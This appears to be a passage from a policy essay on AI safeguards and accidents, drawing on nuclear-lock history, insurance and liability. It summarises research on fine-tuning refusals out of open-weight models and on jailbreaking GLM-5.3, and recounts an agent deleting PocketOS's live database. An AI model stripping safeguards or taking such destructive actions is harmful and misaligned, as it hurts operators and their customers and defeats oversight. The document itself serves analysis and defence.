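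### Removing the safeguards

#### Open-weight models

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals by training it further. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, and it then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in their tests. A user who runs the model at home can also leave out any classifier the developer supplies.

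Operators can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. In another 2023 study, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training models further on harmless examples could make them more likely to answer dangerous requests. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork could therefore make it less safe and not notice unless someone retests its refusals.

Developers are looking for safeguards that are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge much better than models with safeguards added later, though it could still use such information when someone supplied it. This approach may help against biological weapons, but it offers little protection from ordinary accidents, which can involve knowledge a useful assistant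 needs, such as how to delete a file.

A more practical answer is to protect the things an agent could damage. Bellovin draws a similar lesson from nuclear locks, which is to find the one path every user has to take "and block it". Every program that deletes a Railway volume has to go through Railway, so the 48-hour delay works the same way for Fable 5 and for an open-weight model that no longer refuses anything. The delay can't protect files on the operator's own computer, but the makers of operating systems and backup software could build in similar delays.

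#### Users who switch safeguards off

Safeguards slow people down, and skilled users often know how to remove them. The Minuteman crews' unlock code of eight zeros is the extreme example. Claude Code has an option to skip all permission checks, and people use it even though its name includes the word "dangerously". Some have good reasons, since an agent in a well-built sandbox doesn't need to ask about every step. But less experienced users may copy the setting without the sandbox and run the agent unsafely.

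Suppliers can make a safeguard less tempting to remove by giving users something in return. The generals accepted nuclear locks when the locks allowed them to place weapons closer to the front. Blair gives a similar reason for the change to the Minuteman code. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the missiles, wanted fewer crews and planned to let one crew member sleep during a shift. That meant relaxing the rule that two people had to watch each other, so the command finally introduced a real code, which crews would receive only with a launch order. Similarly, a sandbox can let an agent work for hours without interrupting its owner.

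Suppliers can also prevent operators from turning off a few safeguards. This is easiest to justify when the safeguard causes little inconvenience and the mistake it prevents would be irreversible. For most businesses, a two-day wait before deletion meets both conditions. It might not suit a company that has to erase someone's personal data immediately, so there should be a way to make exceptions, preferably one that an agent can't use by itself.

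#### Operators who become careless

People may take more risks when a safety device makes them feel protected, but this doesn't always happen. In a study from the 1980s, Munich taxi drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as drivers without them. By contrast, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that greater seat belt use saved lives in the US, with no significant evidence that people drove more dangerously when they wore them.

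A very effective safeguard can still reduce harm even if operators become much more careless. If delayed deletion lets customers recover from 90% of mistaken deletions, they would have to make ten times as many mistakes to lose as much data as they did without it. A warning that prevents only 10% of mistakes would lose its benefit if careless behaviour rose by 11%.

Carelessness is more dangerous when people trust a safeguard to do something it can't. A customer who hears that Railway can undo deletions might stop keeping separate backups, and then lose everything when an agent erases the data inside a volume. Railway could reduce this risk by stating the limits of the delay when a customer turns backups off.

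### Who can change a safeguard after delivery?

The US never sold the nuclear weapons it fitted with coded locks, called permissive action links, and American officers guarded them even on allied bases. The US could withdraw permission to use a weapon by withholding or changing the code. But technicians had to work on each weapon to repair or replace its lock, which is one reason adoption took so long.

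A supplier that hosts its model also keeps possession of it and can change the safeguards for every customer at once. Anthropic developed and tested Fable 5's new classifier in less than three weeks.

| Safeguard | Who can change it after delivery | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | US weapons laboratories and armed forces, one weapon at a time | The same organisations |
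| Classifier on a hosted model | The supplier, for all users at once | The supplier |
| Railway's delayed deletion | Railway, for all customers at once | Railway |
| Refusals in an open-weight model | Anyone, on their own copy | Anyone, on their own copy |

A locked nuclear weapon stays unusable until someone sends the code, whereas a hosted model usually keeps working until the supplier intervenes. Requiring authorization before use is safer when the supplier fails to notice a problem. But it would be impractical for most AI users, who would need permission for each task and couldn't use the model whenever the connection failed.

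With central control, one mistake can also affect everybody. A faulty update could weaken the safeguards for millions of users overnight, or block a harmless request that a hospital's agent makes every evening. Suppliers could reduce this risk by trying changes on a small share of users first and giving businesses time to test them. They might have to skip that testing time when a dangerous fault needs immediate repair, so operators who can't tolerate an interruption need a way to do the work without the model.

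## What helps when the capability will reach unready operators anyway?

A supplier can repair the safeguards on a hosted model for every customer at once, but this protects fewer people once an open-weight model can do the same work. How soon that happens depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In early December 2026, the lag was about three months on one general measure, and the latest estimate for skill at cyberattacks was six to seven months.

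### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the days since a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a general index 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so launch-day figures understate the usual lag.

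In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, which gave an average lag of four months. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than closed ones do and leading companies do not always release their best models.

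*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, still judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Lee and Barry assessed its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They used different tests from AISI, so their higher figure doesn't show that the lag is growing.

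| Researchers | Period in 2026 | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December | A general index | 3 months |

Amazon published the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, less than six months after the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. Ergo matched Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. That index measures general ability, so Ergo may be worse than Fable 5 at cyberattacks, but anyone can now download it.

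For many accidents, open-weight models may no longer lag behind frontier models. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and by June GLM-5.2 matched that model on AISI's short tasks. Much weaker models can also send a delete command. Cost is unlikely to keep beginners away either, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

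### The adaptation buffer

The months before a dangerous capability becomes widely available are useful if people spend them preparing. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It starts when experts can clearly see or forecast what AI will soon be able to do, and it ends when almost anyone can use that capability. Governments and developers can therefore lengthen it by delaying the wide release or by forecasting the capability earlier.

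Toner's examples of how to use that time are about preparing for attacks. For cyberattacks, she suggests teaching the owners of power and water systems what to expect, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. She presents these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field. Most of them would take years.

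The first well-documented buffer was much shorter, at less than six months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete cyberattacks by itself. They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI and Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

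Defenders used the buffer mainly to find flaws, and most of those that Anthropic reported to open-source projects were still unfixed in November. A fix can also create danger until users install it, because attackers can study its code to learn what was wrong. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox security fixes before most users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, as well as find more flaws.

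Preparing for accidents is easier in one respect, because early customers of hosted models have the accidents first, while a supplier can still study the logs. Railway, for example, changed its rules on deletion within a week of the PocketOS accident. A careless agent won't search for a way around the new rules as an attacker would, although it may find one by accident. But the company that learns from an accident needs to share the lesson, and nobody was required to tell Railway's competitors.

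### Restrict or adapt?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states for as long as possible. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. They would therefore restrict AI that can design biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Infrastructure is hard to defend because an attacker needs only one flaw, and a power station may run old software that its owner can't update without stopping the plant.

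One proposal includes three kinds of control, modelled on those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips and could require chips that report their location and switch themselves off if smuggled. Developers would protect model weights from theft. They would also build safeguards against dangerous requests into their models, much as companies that make synthetic DNA refuse orders for known pathogens.

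Toner objects that these controls try to restrict a fixed level of ability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She doesn't object to restrictions that gain a year or two, only to making permanent restriction the main plan.

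Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think restrictions can delay wide access by a few months at most, and that a government that wanted a longer delay would have to license open-weight models and even ordinary hosted access. They would rather fund security testing in schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which would also help against attacks that don't involve AI. In their 2025 essay for the institute, they argued that if only a few models exist, a flaw in one affects everybody who relies on it, as happened when computer worms spread through Windows in the 2000s.

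Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, see adaptation as an addition to restrictions. They describe how harm develops, from the use of an AI system to the first harmful event and then to its wider effects, and look for a measure at each stage. Their scheme covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and it fits the PocketOS case well:

| Stage | What happened at PocketOS | What could have helped |
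|---|---|---|
| Use | The agent could read a token with too much power | Avoid: a token that can't delete data |
| First harm | The agent deleted the live database | Defend: a delay before deletion |
| Wider effects | Car rental firms had no record of their bookings | Remedy: a recent backup elsewhere, or a printed list of the day's customers |

#### Where they disagree

One factual dispute is about how long restrictions can delay the spread of a capability. The measured lags support Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months, but they were measured while companies were allowed to publish the weights of very capable models. A ban on publication might lengthen the lag considerably if the US and China both enforced it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would have its own reasons to cooperate, since terrorists threaten it too. China's draft export list gives their argument some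 support, because it would ban exports of AI technology for writing malicious code, but it would also license open-weight publication almost automatically.

They also disagree about whether powerful AI helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software anyone could download has been better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and that it became a standard tool for defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar argument about open-weight models. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a website that distributes such models, says they can help fend off millions of attacks, and his company used GLM-5.2 in its own defence. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both may be right, since Hugging Face employs many engineers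 who can start using a new model immediately.

Better data would not settle the whole argument. Kapoor and Narayanan think a government needs a very strong reason to restrict companies and users who have harmed nobody, especially by emergency order. Hendrycks and colleagues give more weight to preventing a catastrophe that might kill millions. Two people could agree that a ban would cut the risk of such a catastrophe from 2% to 1% and still disagree about whether to impose it.

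#### What applies to accidents

Backups, delays and recovery plans work whether harm is deliberate or accidental. Toner's point about falling costs also applies to accidents, because lower prices make models easier to get for careless people as much as for criminals. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more matters little in an accident, because nobody is attacking. Chip tracking and background checks against terrorists would also miss an unready operator such as the owner of a car rental company.

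The argument about liberty is weaker for some accidents. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting people who aren't responsible for the harm, but a careless operator usually bears some responsibility. Requiring such an operator to keep a backup restricts the right person and is a small burden, whereas a ban on publishing models would still restrict everyone.

### Do other people's accidents matter?

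In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents mostly hurt the country that regulates AI badly, so each country has a reason to be careful. They think civilian AI accidents are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but didn't race to build power stations to the same extent, partly because local people feared accidents.

The former US navy secretary Richard Danzig had been more pessimistic about military technology in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security. He argued that armed forces competing for superiority adopt complicated systems before they understand them. A pathogen, computer virus or AI system that escapes from another country's laboratory, he warned, could become "as much our problem as theirs". Even the leading country can't protect itself just by being careful, because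 a less careful rival may have the accident. Danzig therefore recommended shared safety standards, agreed ways to report accidents and joint plans for dealing with them.

Computer viruses have already behaved this way. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed mainly at Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and, presumably by accident, the Russian oil company Rosneft.

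Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, so they disagree with Danzig less than they seem to. Most accidents like the one at PocketOS stay local. But the damage may spread if an agent attacks the wrong network or releases a program that copies itself, and an experimental military system could start a war. The case for helping a rival is strongest for systems like these.

### What nuclear states shared

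Nuclear powers have sometimes helped each other with safety even when they were enemies. In December 1962, six months after President Kennedy ordered coded locks for NATO's nuclear weapons, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would copy it. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want tight control of their weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the American example influenced them.

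Sharing the idea of a lock was easier than sharing its design, because the design of a lock built deep inside a weapon reveals something about how the weapon works. In the 1990s Chinese scientists asked for help with locks, and the Clinton administration refused, partly for this reason. France had received more help. Richard Ullman (1989) revealed in *The Covert French Connection* that French scientists described their plans and American officials told them when they were on the wrong track. This method, called negative guidance, was meant to get around US secrecy law. But the help also covered missiles and warheads, so it made the French arsenal more powerful as well as safer.

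#### The limits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, bars the recognised nuclear powers from helping any other state to make, acquire or gain control over nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so under the treaty it is still a non-nuclear state.

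It is unclear whether supplying a lock for a bomb counts as helping a state with its weapons. A lock doesn't make a bomb explode, and it could prevent a catastrophe. But a state that trusts its locks may be able to keep more weapons ready for use, and an engineer who explains how to fit a lock may have to discuss the rest of the weapon. Fences, guards and staff checks raise fewer legal problems because they are separate from the weapon.

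#### Pakistan after 2001

The US faced this problem after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when officials feared that terrorists might steal a Pakistani nuclear weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the US had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision equipment, detectors for nuclear material and training. The administration debated sharing the locks it used on its own weapons, but decided against it. Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. Harold Agnew, who had seen the lone sentry guarding a loaded aircraft in Germany, thought the US should share the locks with any country that acquired the bomb.

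As far as is publicly known, nobody has stolen a Pakistani nuclear weapon. This is weak evidence that American help worked, since Pakistan's army had strong reasons to guard the weapons anyway. Pakistan would not let the Americans see where it used much of the equipment, so they could not properly check the results.

#### Reactor operators after Chernobyl

Operators of nuclear power stations have gone much further. A reactor near Leningrad had suffered fuel damage in 1975, but the lessons did not reach the staff of a reactor of the same type at Chernobyl. When that reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. The accident turned voters in other countries against nuclear power, so Western companies had a financial interest in the safety of Soviet reactors.

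In 1989 companies from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It sends engineers from other companies to a nuclear station for two or three weeks to watch the staff and point out weaknesses. The reports are confidential, which encourages honesty but prevents the public from checking whether a station fixed its problems. Unplanned automatic shutdowns became much rarer worldwide in the 1990s, though better equipment and national regulators also contributed. The company whose reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011 was a member. After the accident, WANO decided to review every station at least once every four years.

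### Does safety help encourage acquisition?

Critics worry about moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they are protected from the consequences. If new nuclear states can expect money and advice, getting the bomb becomes more attractive. Help may also free the recipient's own money for more weapons. Some American critics made this objection to the Nunn–Lugar programme, which began in 1991 and through which the US paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union.

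Some evidence supports the objection. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they felt threatened. Locks on nuclear weapons made American generals more willing to put them near the front line. Pakistan's arsenal grew several times larger in the two decades after 2001.

None of this shows that help with safety makes countries seek nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann studied agreements that supplied technology, materials and know-how, which are much more useful for building a bomb than security equipment such as fences. Pakistan had its weapons before the American help began, and it was competing with India. A hundred million dollars over about six years is also too small an incentive to start a programme that costs billions and brings sanctions. Nunn–Lugar money went partly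 to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave up the weapons they had inherited. The kind of help therefore matters a great deal, because guards and detectors are hard to turn into a larger arsenal, whereas advice on warheads contributes directly to one.

The objection is even weaker for small AI operators. Anyone can install an agent for free, so a guide to safe permissions hardly makes it easier to get one, though it may reassure some people enough to try.

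Helping a rival developer is riskier, because safety work can also make a model more useful. Training models on human judgements of their answers began partly as safety research, and OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT. A company that teaches a competitor how to make its agents follow instructions reliably may prevent an accident, but may also improve the competitor's product. Advice on containing a model or stopping it quickly carries less of this risk.

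### What exists for AI operators

#### Published methods and peer review

Free guidance and tools are available to operators. The US standards agency NIST published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023, the software security non-profit OWASP publishes a list of the main dangers of agents, and Anthropic has released the code for an agent sandbox. No published study seems to have measured whether any of these reduces accidents. These resources mostly reach people who already know they need them, so a host that builds the same limits into its product will probably protect more beginners.

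Developers have also tried something like WANO's reviews. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 found serious weaknesses in the company's argument. Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers are not all reviewed on a regular schedule. A review of a developer also doesn't show whether its customers give their agents too much access.

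#### Incident reports

The AI Incident Database collects cases from the news, so it misses those that journalists don't find interesting, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. California has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026. That term covers events such as stolen weights or a loss of control that injures someone, so an agent that deletes a company's bookings wouldn't qualify. In Europe, deployers of high-risk systems won't have to report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities until December 2027.

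Aviation offers a better model for small mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own errors confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to warn others about confusing procedures or equipment. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to calculate an accident rate, but they show which mistakes are common. Another Railway customer lost a volume 11 days before PocketOS did, and other hosts could have learned of it through a similar reporting system for AI.

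#### Help for small organisations

Most of the direct help in 2026, such as OpenAI's subsidised access and its work with open-source projects, is for fixing security flaws. Broader help could look like Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that certifies organisations with five basic protections, including prompt software updates and limits on who can use which accounts. Small British organisations that certify everything they run can get free insurance.

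The UK government says organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to apply for a certificate, so the scheme probably accounts for only part of the difference. The scheme's rules on accounts could already prevent some accidents with agents. A version for AI could also require organisations to restore a backup and check what each agent can delete.

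#### Insurance

Insurers can demand precautions before they sell a policy, and they see claims from many customers. But in late 2025 the large American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Since January 2026 insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. They fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, and the same clustering makes average accident rates misleading.

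Specialist insurers have begun to cover AI risks. Armilla insures against losses caused by AI errors, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests agents against its own standard before insuring them. Both are too new for anyone to know whether their customers have fewer accidents. Experience with cyber insurance is only moderately encouraging. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore (2020) found that insurers offered useful help after an attack, but market pressures limited how far they made customers improve their security beforehand.

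#### Liability

Courts can make operators pay for the harm their AI systems do to others. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had given him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case shows that an operator can't easily avoid liability by blaming its AI system, although the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

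The EU's revised Product Liability Directive exposes suppliers to new liability for software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for destroyed data as well as injuries, but not for data used for professional purposes, so a company like PocketOS couldn't use it to recover the cost of lost bookings. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Even where liability applies, it can be hard to prove what caused the harm, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

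Small operators present another problem, because they can't pay for a large accident. Imagine a firm worth $100,000 whose agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1,000. It would have no financial reason to spend $5,000 on a safeguard that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the premium reflected the full expected damage, because the safeguard would then save the firm far more than it cost. The insurer would also have a reason to check the firm's precautions, such as whether it had tested restoring its backups.
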